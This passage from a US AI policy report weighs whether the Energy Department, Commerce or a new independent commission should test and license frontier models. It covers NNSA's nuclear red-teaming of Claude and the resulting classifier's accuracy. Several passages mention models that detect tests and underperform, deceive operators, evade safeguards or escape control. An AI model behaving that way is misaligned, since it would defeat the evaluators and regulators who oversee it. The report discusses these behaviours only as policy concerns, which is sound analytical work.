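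Supporters have mostly praised compulsory testing rather than the Energy Department. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the bill as an attempt at "transparency, accountability, and guardrails", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network came closer to arguing for the department, citing an "urgent need" to strengthen its ability to test advanced systems for strategic risks (Office of Senator Blackburn, *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, 2026).

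Colson was endorsing a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that contains an Energy programme of the same name. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the programme has the same duty to take part and a similar ban on deployment. The most detailed criticism of the idea is also about her version. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argues that CAISI already has relationships with the developers and the laboratories, and that nobody has explained why Energy should duplicate its work. This objection is especially strong against Blackburn's draft because it would also write CAISI into statute. S. 2938 never mentions CAISI, so developers could still face two sets of government testers with no rule about how they should cooperate.

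The foundation also objects that the programme comes with no money. S. 2938 has the same defect, since it authorises no funds and no special hiring or pay. S. 5616, by contrast, authorised $50 million for an office that would mostly have read developers' own test results. Within 90 days, Energy would have to take people and computers from other work to run tests harder than anything S. 5616 required of Commerce.

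The foundation's strongest point is that a copy of the weights in government hands gives foreign spies another place to steal a model from. Energy's security record is poor. The foundation counts 159 successful intrusions into the department's systems between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into business networks at Energy and its nuclear weapons agency in the SolarWinds breach of 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant in Kansas City that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Frontier models shouldn't be kept on business networks, and these cases don't show that Energy's classified systems are unsafe. But S. 2938 sets no security standard for the weights it lets the Secretary demand. Congress could fix this by requiring Energy to keep them only on classified systems, or to test on the developer's premises where possible.

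The foundation's preferred alternative, voluntary testing at CAISI, has held up less well. In April 2026 the foundation described it as a "healthy equilibrium". Two months later Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and the foundation concluded that licensing had arrived in practice.

Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, makes a different argument for Commerce. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), she said at an event in September 2026 that her bill would put responsibility for AI safety there, "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of burying it in the national security apparatus. She did not name Energy in that remark, but a programme of classified tests with no duty to publish is open to the same complaint. An amendment requiring unclassified summaries would address much of that complaint.

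### A year before the Senate Commerce Committee

The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles legislation on NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The committee would therefore have to approve giving the Energy Department work that an agency under its jurisdiction already does.

Blackburn, who sits on the committee and chairs one of its subcommittees, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said this might be enough to get the bill considered, but that the industry's opposition could still stop it. In June, Legisletter still listed the referral as the bill's latest action.

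In September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they cited recent break-ins by "rogue AI agent swarms" and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". But Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, was working on a different AI bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

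Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing "some of this informally", and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Most of the informal testing he could have meant takes place at Commerce. If Congress does not pass S. 2938 before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

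## What Energy's national laboratories could contribute

S. 2938 assumes that the Energy Department can test frontier models, mainly because it has 17 national laboratories. The laboratories also matter to proposals for a regulator in Commerce, because Commerce depends on Energy for knowledge of nuclear weapons.

### Staff, computers and two kinds of expertise

The laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a Senate bill of July 2024. Most of them work on subjects other than AI. The bill would have had the department hire and train at least 500 more researchers to meet the demand for AI talent, so its sponsors evidently thought the department had too few. Staff with security clearances would be the hardest for a licensing agency to find elsewhere. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design and maintain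 the country's nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration, and many of their employees already hold clearances and work in buildings approved for classified material.

The laboratories also own some of the world's largest scientific computers. Their machines took the top three places in the November 2025 Top500 ranking, although AI companies rarely enter their clusters. Venado, a computer at Los Alamos, moved to a classified network in 2025 and runs OpenAI's reasoning models there, according to NNSA (2025). It has about 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, Venado would need about three years to reach the 10^26 threshold. Venado is therefore too slow to train a frontier model, but testers only have to run a finished model many times and sometimes retrain it briefly. Seven laboratories have dedicated AI testbeds, and staff use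 some of them for red-teaming, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*.

The laboratories' computers may not be free for an urgent review. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million NNSA project that began in December 2025. One reason it gives for the project is that limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The project's budget also has to cover wildfire monitoring and software for radiation emergencies. A case for funding may overstate a shortage, but this one casts doubt on whether Energy could start a broad testing programme within the 90 days that S. 2938 allows.

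The laboratories' main expertise is in weapons, which is only part of what examiners need. A weapons scientist can judge whether a model's answer is correct and whether it would save a weapon-builder time. Examiners also need to know how AI systems behave to judge whether the model has shown everything it can do, or has detected the test and is underperforming. Without that knowledge, they could pass a model that had hidden its ability.

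In the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), Energy and Commerce agreed on a rough division of AI testing. Energy would lead tests for nuclear and radiological threats and carry out tests for chemical and biological ones, using classified information where necessary. Commerce would lead unclassified tests for a wider range of threats, including cyberattack and the two that matter most for superintelligence, autonomy and loss of control.

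### The nuclear tests of Claude

Energy's best-documented tests of a frontier model began in April 2024, when NNSA started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether it would give people dangerous nuclear information. The testers later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the pilot ran until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. A company cannot easily run such a test alone, because the people assessing the answers have to know the secrets.

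Anthropic has described the work in some detail but gives no results from the red-teaming itself. The public result was a classifier that looks for worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. NNSA gave the company a list of warning signs that separate such conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, written at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA then checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent.

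The lack of false alarms in the test is only limited evidence that the classifier rarely flags harmless conversations. The three percentages imply that only about 80 of every 300 prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless conversations would still have had about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of those 80. Since nearly all real conversations are harmless, even a small error rate could produce more false alarms than true ones. Once the classifier was running, Anthropic did find false alarms when people discussed nuclear weapons in connection with news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was switched on.

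Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls the exercise "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude was not trained on nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. She is right that a model may pass such a test because it lacks the knowledge. But someone has to check whether a model has that knowledge, and only people with clearances can recognise a secret in its output. Her argument also weakens as models get better at working out things that were not in their training data.

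The tests gave Energy's NNSA no power to stop Anthropic from releasing either model or to make another developer submit one. Anthropic offered its method to other companies to use "if they choose", whereas a licensing agency could make a safeguard like this a condition of approval.

### Energy's powers over private companies

Energy already regulates some private businesses. Under the Natural Gas Act, companies need the department's permission to export natural gas, which it must grant unless it finds the export contrary to the public interest. Energy can also order power plants to run in an emergency. In May 2025, when a Michigan coal plant was about to close, the department ordered it to stay open for 90 days, and had renewed the order twice by the end of the year. Emergency orders under the July 2026 FRONTIER Act could become long-term restrictions in the same way.

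The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the Department of Energy a power that might extend to some AI models. The Act forbids Americans to help produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad without authorisation from the Secretary of Energy, who needs the State Department's agreement and must first consult Commerce, Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The department's rules cover technical assistance as well as equipment, so they might apply to a model that gave foreign users detailed help with this work. The government also interprets the Act as making nuclear weapons-design information secret as soon as anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 it used that interpretation to get a court order against a magazine, *The Progressive*, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

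These powers depend on nuclear content, so they would not let Energy examine a model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computers, or refuse permission to train one that might escape control. Energy also does not license civilian reactors. In 1974, Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, one of Energy's forerunners, and gave that work to a separate commission.

Another law from 1974 might help a licensing agency find developers who do not come forward. It allows the Energy Department to require information from major energy consumers, which include the largest data centres. The department could learn where they are and how much electricity they use, but not which company's model is being trained inside. The law exists to produce information about energy, so if Congress wants an AI regulator to use that information, it should say so explicitly.

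### Why a laboratory cannot issue a licence

Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories. Sandia's scientists, for example, work for the Honeywell subsidiary that operates the laboratory rather than for the government. This lets the laboratories pay salaries outside the civil service scales, which helps them hire AI specialists. But federal contracting guidance reserves licence approval for government officials. A laboratory could report that a model gives substantial help with a weapon, but an official would have to hear the developer's reply, weigh the evidence, sign any refusal of a licence and defend it in court.

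Licensing also calls for different habits from research. A regulator with a 90-day deadline may have to decide on an ambiguous result without running another experiment, as a scientist could, and then treat the next applicant the same way. Energy has officials who make such decisions about gas and nuclear exports, but it would have to recruit or retrain people to make them about AI.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that contractor-run research centres assess frontier models while federal agencies keep the final decision. It objects that under the June 2026 executive order the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It favours the research centres because their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend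 on developers for income. The centres it names work for the Defense Department. Most of Energy's laboratories have the same legal status, but their dealings with AI companies make it harder to call them independent.

### From the 2024 bills to the Genesis Mission

Congress considered two bills in 2024 to expand Energy's work on AI. The July bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, $12 billion in total. A version introduced in September, reproduced in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), would have authorised $300 million a year for six years, $1.8 billion in total.

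The July bill included a programme to evaluate and reduce AI's risks, and would have required Energy to classify dangers, including models deceiving their operators or acting against human intentions. The September bill called for research on risks, a similar classification and a review of the department's own policies, but omitted the evaluation programme. Neither bill would have let Energy demand a developer's model or block its release, and both lapsed when that Congress ended.

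Even the cheaper bill would have provided three times the annual sum that the June 2026 House draft proposed for CAISI. But both bills would have mainly funded AI development, including datasets, computers and, in the July bill's words, "best-in-class AI foundation models". Any testers would have worked inside an organisation that was itself trying to build advanced models.

President Trump's Genesis Mission, which he ordered on 24 November 2025, also concentrates on using AI. Energy leads the programme, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). It had 297 projects by October 2026 (Department of Energy, *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science*, 2026), and that month the department announced another $159 million in awards (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing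 initiatives*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the laboratories best placed to run classified tests, lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion and critical minerals. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) puts the programme at $5 billion.

The mission will probably improve the laboratories' knowledge of AI, but it also competes with safety testing for staff and computers. Zhang reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it. If the budgets of established research programmes are at risk, a testing programme without its own funding, such as the one in S. 2938, would be in a weak position.

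One aim of this work, self-improving AI, bears directly on superintelligence. In a request to industry, NNSA sought partners to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". A 2025 budget law uses similar language and provides $150 million for the laboratories to build models with companies, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. CSIS explains that discoveries at the laboratories would train models, which would then help design the next experiments. This is much narrower than AI that builds its own successors, but a licensing agency would have to decide how much self-improvement to allow. If Energy were that agency, it would be setting the limit while funding self-improving AI itself.

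### Partners, suppliers and landlords

In December 2025 Energy announced Genesis Mission agreements with 24 organisations (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, the five companies whose models CAISI tests by agreement. Some of the 24 had active projects with the department, while others had only expressed interest.

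Several of these companies also supply the laboratories. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic says Lawrence Livermore uses Claude. The arrangements can go beyond purchases. When Energy and the chipmaker AMD announced a $1 billion partnership in October 2025, an official told Reuters that AMD would provide machines and capital, Energy would host the machines, and the two would share the computing power.

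In July 2025 the department also chose four of its sites, including the Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge, to host private AI data centres and power plants. If a frontier developer trained a model at one of them, a licensing office in Energy would be judging its own department's tenant.

Energy's conflict of interest differs from Commerce's because Energy wants the models for its own scientists, while Commerce wants American companies to sell them abroad. Refusing a licence could delay a laboratory's research or deprive weapons scientists of a tool they relied on. Energy's leaders have also tied their reputations to rapid progress. At a 2025 event where the department's scientists tried out models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Secretary Chris Wright compared the collaboration to the Manhattan Project, according to The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in ‘AI Jam’ with OpenAI,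 Anthropic*.

Some of the conflict of interest would remain even if Energy only tested models and another agency decided whether to license them. A researcher who needs OpenAI's engineers for one project might be asked to evaluate OpenAI's model for another. Congress could require separate testing staff and bar a laboratory from assessing any model it helped build. With 17 laboratories, Energy could usually find a laboratory without close ties to the applicant, except for nuclear-related evaluations, which few laboratories can do.

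The partnerships also create a security problem. CSIS warns that hackers trying to steal an AI company's secrets from a laboratory's network could appear to be probing nuclear systems, which might provoke a much stronger response than theft would justify. Test computers, even classified ones, should therefore have no connection to the weapons programme or the joint research projects.

### Testing in one department and deciding in another

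The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already pays Energy's laboratories for technical studies and then makes its own licensing decisions. An AI regulator could do the same. It could then start with a small staff, nuclear secrets could stay at the laboratories that hold them, and the testers would not be responsible for processing applications quickly.

Reps. Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs appear to favour a split of this kind. Their ATOMIC Act, introduced in July 2026, would have the laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks, including the release of sensitive information, evasion of safeguards and deceptive behaviour (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). NNSA would run the programme (ExchangeMonitor, *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee*, 2026). Four months later, they published the outline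 of the SAFE AI Act, which would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to block a model's release.

The two departments have tried dividing the work without a statute. Under their 2024 memorandum, Commerce leads negotiations with companies for access to models, and Energy makes its "best effort" to provide computing time. In November 2024 Commerce's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, as the Department of Energy announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). The institute chaired it, and the first members included Energy and ten of its laboratories, according to MeriTalk. It covered subjects including nuclear and biological security, cyberattack and conventional military uses. The task force let specialists work together but gave them no power to give companies orders.

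The memorandum is a weak foundation for licensing. Its terms create no legally binding obligations and move no money or staff between the departments. It runs for five years, until August 2029, but either side can leave with 30 days' notice. If Energy needed its computers for something else, Commerce could ask for access again but could not require it. A newer agreement between NIST and Energy's Office of Science, signed under the Genesis Mission, is about using AI to speed up research.

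The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* would give the cooperation a legal basis. NIST would run a pilot programme to develop standards for measuring AI systems, and a new memorandum would have to give NIST access to Energy's staff and facilities. That access would be "as determined by the Secretary of Energy", so the Secretary could still put Energy's own work first. If the departments used all the time allowed for the memorandum, a working group and its strategy, they would have only about three months left to build the testbeds before the two-year deadline. The bill covers only AI that federal agencies use and has no licensing provisions, so it would test cooperation but not provide a model for approving releases.

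The administration gave the laboratories no definite role in its review of frontier models. The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the NSA decide which models it covers. It requires consultation with Commerce but never names Energy, which could take part only as one of the "other agencies". The choice of the NSA makes sense because the order is mainly about cyberattack. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by August the NSA had a key role in the testing and wanted access to "all" models. A licensing agency would therefore have to coordinate with at least two outside testers, one for nuclear weapons and one for cyberattack.

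Secrecy would make the split harder to manage. The 2024 memorandum lets Energy brief only those Commerce staff who have clearances and a need to know on classified results. An official could refuse a licence based on a summary, and the developer might not be able to see the evidence when it appealed. NNSA's list of warning signs for Anthropic shows that testers can sometimes write a useful version of their results at a lower classification. Congress could require such a version with every test report.

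Responsibility could also become unclear. If a laboratory reports that a model gives "moderate" help to a weapon-builder, Commerce approves the model and a disaster follows, Commerce can blame an unclear report, while Energy can point out that it never approved anything. The agencies may also miss dangers that arise in combination. Energy might find that a model knows little about weapons, and Commerce might find that the model sometimes evades control, without anyone asking what it could learn after escaping.

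Export licensing offers a partial solution, because it gives Energy a formal say and a right of appeal. An AI statute could also bar Commerce from approving a model until the laboratories have reported, and specify that a missed deadline counts as neither a pass nor a refusal. It could fund the testing from licence fees rather than the laboratories' research budgets. The statute would have to require consultation explicitly, or Commerce could skip interagency review, as it did in June 2026.

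## Proposals for a new independent regulator

Commerce and Energy both have other goals that could compete with safety, and dividing the work between them would not remove either conflict. In 2023, before Commerce had an AI testing centre, several senators wanted to create an independent agency whose only job would be regulating AI. Since then, the Supreme Court has ruled that the President can dismiss the leaders of such agencies at will, so a new regulator would be less independent than those senators expected.

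### From Altman's testimony to a licensing framework

On 16 May 2023, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired, with Hawley as its senior Republican. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would impose. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman's first choice was a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. Altman also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and audits by independent experts.

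Altman proposed licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can), and did not think the models of 2023 needed a licensing agency. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but he preferred a threshold based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. An ability threshold would match the rules more closely to the danger, but it would be harder to apply before training.

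The law firm Pillsbury lists Senators Lindsey Graham, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a new agency. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence. Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through the agencies that already oversee them. Senator Chris Coons replied that those agencies were short of resources and lacked many of the powers they would need.

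Hawley and Blumenthal, who would soon propose a licensing body themselves, were more doubtful. Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal warned that the companies would "run circles around" even ten new agencies unless Congress gave those agencies money and scientific expertise.

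Blumenthal and Hawley's September 2023 framework addressed Hawley's doubts better than Blumenthal's. As reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), it called for an "independent oversight body" with strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, and would have let injured people sue. It did not specify how the body would get its experts.

Companies would have had to register with the proposed regulator if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The regulator could have audited applicants and might have shared enforcement with state attorneys general. It would also have published a database of models and incidents, and studied AI's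 effects on employment.

The framework left out most of what a licensing statute needs. It did not specify who would lead the body, who could dismiss them or what its budget would be. It gave no test for when a general-purpose model was "sophisticated" and no grounds for refusing a licence. Read literally, its conditions covered a developer's programmes rather than their results, so a company with a good testing programme might have qualified even if its model did badly in the tests. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Congress would first have to define the key elements of a licensing scheme.

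Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. In September 2025 he and Hawley instead introduced S. 2938, the bill for compulsory testing at Energy. They did not explain in their announcement why they had moved away from an independent body, but the framework covered consumer protection, children's safety and faked images, which have little to do with Energy's work. S. 2938 concentrates more on weapons and loss of control, which suit Energy's laboratories better, and a new body could hardly have started testing as quickly as the bill requires.

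By September 2025, President Trump had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a leading independent agency, and the dismissals may also have influenced these proposals.

### Two designs for a commission

Two other bills set out in detail how a new commission would work, although their sponsors designed them mainly for social media and other online platforms. Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch reintroduced the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* two days after Altman testified. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* in July. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended.

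Each bill would have created a commission of five members, whom the President would appoint to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three could belong to the same party, and three would make a quorum, the minimum number needed to do business. The bills differ in most other respects:

| | Bennet and Welch | Warren and Graham |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of commissioners | no rule | only for neglect of duty or malfeasance |
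| Annual funding authorised | $100 million in 2023, rising to $500 million for 2027 to 2032 | $500 million with no end date, plus penalties not returned to consumers |
| Hiring | civil service rules, plus unpaid volunteers | civil service rules |
| Conflict rules | cover commissioners, staff and their immediate families | cover commissioners and staff |
| Industry seats on advisory bodies | 6 of 18 | 5 of 15 |
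| Licensing office | none | Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms |

The hiring provisions are weaker than they first appear. Both bills would pay commissioners on the higher scale that the Securities and Exchange Commission uses, but neither extends that scale to the engineers who would do the technical work. S. 5616, the 2024 bill for an office in Commerce, was better because it allowed special pay for up to 50 specialists. Bennet and Welch would let their commission recruit unpaid software engineers and data scientists to look for violations. Volunteers might be able to spot deceptive websites, but examining a frontier model requires long, confidential work, and many of the people qualified to do it are employees of the developers.

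Under the Warren-Graham bill, commissioners could not buy shares in a platform company but could keep shares that a spouse had received as pay. General federal law would usually bar a commissioner in that position from working on that company's cases. In an industry with only a few leading developers, that commissioner would miss much of the agency's work. The Bennet-Welch rule is better because it also forbids close relatives from holding such shares.

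The Warren-Graham licensing office could not have refused a licence, because the bill orders it to grant one to every operator of a platform that the commission designates as dominant. The office could later ask the commission to revoke the licence, but only for repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct that had caused significant harm and that the company had not tried to correct. The operator would have 180 days to respond, and the commission another 180 days to rule. The revocation would take effect a year after that, or later if the company went to court. A company that lost its licence could not operate in the United States, but a dangerous platform could stay in business for about two years after the office asked for revocation, which would be far too slow for AI.

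Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things* connected this office with the debate about licensing AI, but the licence would have covered operators of large platforms rather than models. The bill defines platforms to include digital assistants and services that answer queries, so a popular chatbot could qualify. To be dominant, a platform would also need tens of millions of American users or many business users, meet further tests of size, and have an owner that controls other businesses' access to customers or essential services. A small company with a dangerous model would need no licence. The commission could require dominant platforms to report AI processes that they "made available to the public", and would have a temporary advisory board on AI rules.

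Bennet and Welch tried harder to cover AI. According to Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), they amended an earlier version of their bill to include algorithm-generated content and to require some platforms to audit their algorithms and assess the risks publicly. But the bill defines a platform as a service that facilitates interactions both "between users" and between users and the service. At the May hearing, Altman had called ChatGPT a "single player experience", which OpenAI could have used to argue that the bill did not apply to it. The bill's strictest rules would also be hard to apply to a chatbot, because they cover only platforms with significant engagement among users.

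Neither commission would have controlled how a company trained a model or used it internally. Congress could borrow their rules on appointments, investigations and hearings for an AI regulator, but it would have to write the licensing provisions from scratch.

### What a new agency would gain and lose

The main argument for a new agency is that it could concentrate on one subject. According to TechTarget, Bennet argued that the country needed a specialised regulator because the FTC and the Justice Department lacked the expert staff and resources for sustained oversight of platforms. At the May hearing, Welch said that Congress had created commissions when railways and Wall Street needed rules, and that it was impossible for Congress to keep up with technology. The leaders of a specialised agency would not also have to manage fisheries, as Commerce does, or weapons programmes, as Energy does,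 and their budget request would show Congress how much AI oversight cost.

A new agency also need not promote the industry. Bennet, Welch and colleagues, including Warren and Graham, wrote to Senate leader Chuck Schumer that their proposed agencies would protect consumers, promote competition and defend the public interest, none of which requires helping AI companies sell more. But the Bennet-Welch commission would also promote the industry to some extent, by encouraging innovation and the creation of new online services. Congress could put similar language into an AI statute, especially if members worried about China. Altman warned the Senate that a new agency might slow American companies and let another country get ahead.

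Supporters sometimes add that a new agency could have its own pay scale. Congress has allowed this at the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose scale both 2023 bills would use for their commissioners. But Congress could also allow special pay at Commerce, as the June 2026 House draft would have done for CAISI's technical experts. Pay is therefore only a weak reason to create a new agency, though it is a reason to write good hiring rules wherever the regulator is housed.

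Cost is a more serious objection to the two 2023 bills than to a new agency in general. The Bennet-Welch bill authorised about $4 billion over ten years. The Warren-Graham bill authorised $500 million a year, five times what the June 2026 draft proposed for CAISI. Both commissions would have regulated privacy, competition and much else across the internet. An agency for frontier AI alone would deal with far fewer companies, though it would need secure computers that a platform regulator would not need.

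Critics of the Warren-Graham bill also complained of duplication. Techdirt's *Senators Warren & Graham Want To Create New Online Speech Police Commission* argued that the FTC and the Justice Department already did most of the proposed commission's work, and that the bill would oddly give those two agencies more power as well. An AI licensing agency would overlap less with them, because neither licenses AI models. It would overlap much more with Commerce. The Foundation for American Innovation objected that testing at Energy would duplicate the work of Commerce's CAISI, and the same objection applies to a new agency. Unless Congress limited the power of Commerce's export bureau, a developer could also get a licence from the new agency and then receive a letter from Commerce ordering it to cut off foreign users.

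Blumenthal's warning about expertise is the hardest objection to answer with money alone. The new agency would have to compete with CAISI, the National Security Agency, the national laboratories and the developers themselves for the same few specialists. Congress could reduce both the shortage and the duplication by moving CAISI's staff and agreements into the new agency. The agency would then start with experienced testers, but many might leave during the move, and Commerce would lose the staff it relies on to judge models for export control.

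Montgomery objected that creating a new agency would delay action on harms that existing agencies could already address. The new agency would have no powers until Congress passed a statute, and would then need time to hire staff and write rules. But every candidate agency would need a new statute to refuse permission to train or release a model, so the delay matters less for that power than Montgomery suggested. Commerce can still use its existing powers in an emergency, as it did with Anthropic's models, and Congress could leave those powers in place until the new agency was ready.

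A new agency could also be captured by the companies it regulates. At the hearing Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported a licensing agency, warned that it might impose burdens only the biggest companies could bear and so "keep out the little players". Altman said that the rules should fall mainly on leaders such as OpenAI and Google. A high compute threshold would exempt most small companies, because few could afford to train a model above it. But the leading companies could still shape the tests in their own favour, and Jonathan Macey's warning about single-industry regulators would apply to the new agency.

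### How the President gained power over independent agencies

When the senators called for an independent regulator in 2023, they could rely on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision from 1935. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, over policy differences, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously that Congress could limit the President's power to dismiss commissioners in this way, because the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court more than that of the executive branch.

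Protection from removal except "for cause" allows a regulator to make an unpopular decision without fearing dismissal. The Warren-Graham bill would have given this protection to both the commissioners and the director of the licensing office. The Bennet-Welch bill would have given commissioners fixed terms but did not mention dismissal, though courts had sometimes inferred protection from a commission's structure.

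In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* reports that their termination letters called their service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", which is not one of the three legal grounds for removal. Slaughter sued. A district court ordered the government to reinstate her, and the appeals court refused to suspend that order because *Humphrey's Executor* was still binding. The Supreme Court then suspended the order and took the case.

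On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that FTC commissioners' protection against removal without cause was unconstitutional, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion. The Court reasoned that Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive power" to a single President, so any official who uses some of that power must answer to the President, who must be free to dismiss the official at any time (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The majority found support for this view in the debates of the first Congress, which created the earliest executive departments in 1789. It also treated *Humphrey's Executor* as an anomaly that later cases had narrowed (DLA Piper, 2026).

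The Court held that the FTC is executive because it writes binding regulations, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States. More generally, an agency uses executive power when it carries out "a congressional mandate against private parties". An AI licensing commission would clearly do so, because it would write safety standards, decide whether a developer could train or release a model, and seek penalties from developers that went ahead without permission. The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but a statute that protected AI commissioners in the same way would almost certainly fail in court.

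Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, answered that the Constitution never mentions dismissal and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She also criticised the majority for making an exception of the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the governors' protection from dismissal because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency could not claim. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the *Cook* ruling as narrow and says it faulted the administration for not letting the governor argue her case before her dismissal.

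The decision may still leave room for an independent body that only advises. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Congress might create a group of experts, protected from dismissal, to study AI and report to its committees. The group could criticise licensing decisions but not make them. It might also need developers' consent to access their models, because forcing a company to submit to tests would look like carrying out a mandate against a private party.

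The Court did not decide whether the President can directly dismiss "inferior officers", the lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint and supervise. The Congressional Research Service says the ruling may also raise doubts about the judges who hear cases inside agencies, and about civil servants' protection from dismissal. An AI regulator would depend heavily on such people. If Congress could still protect the regulator's chief examiner, the examiner could report that a model was dangerous without risking dismissal. The commissioners might still approve the model, but they would have to do so despite a written finding that it was dangerous.

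### What would still separate a commission from a Commerce office

Even if the President could dismiss its members, a commission would not report to the Commerce Secretary, who also has to promote exports. The Warren-Graham commission could also bring its own lawsuits, so it would not always need the Justice Department's agreement to pursue a case.

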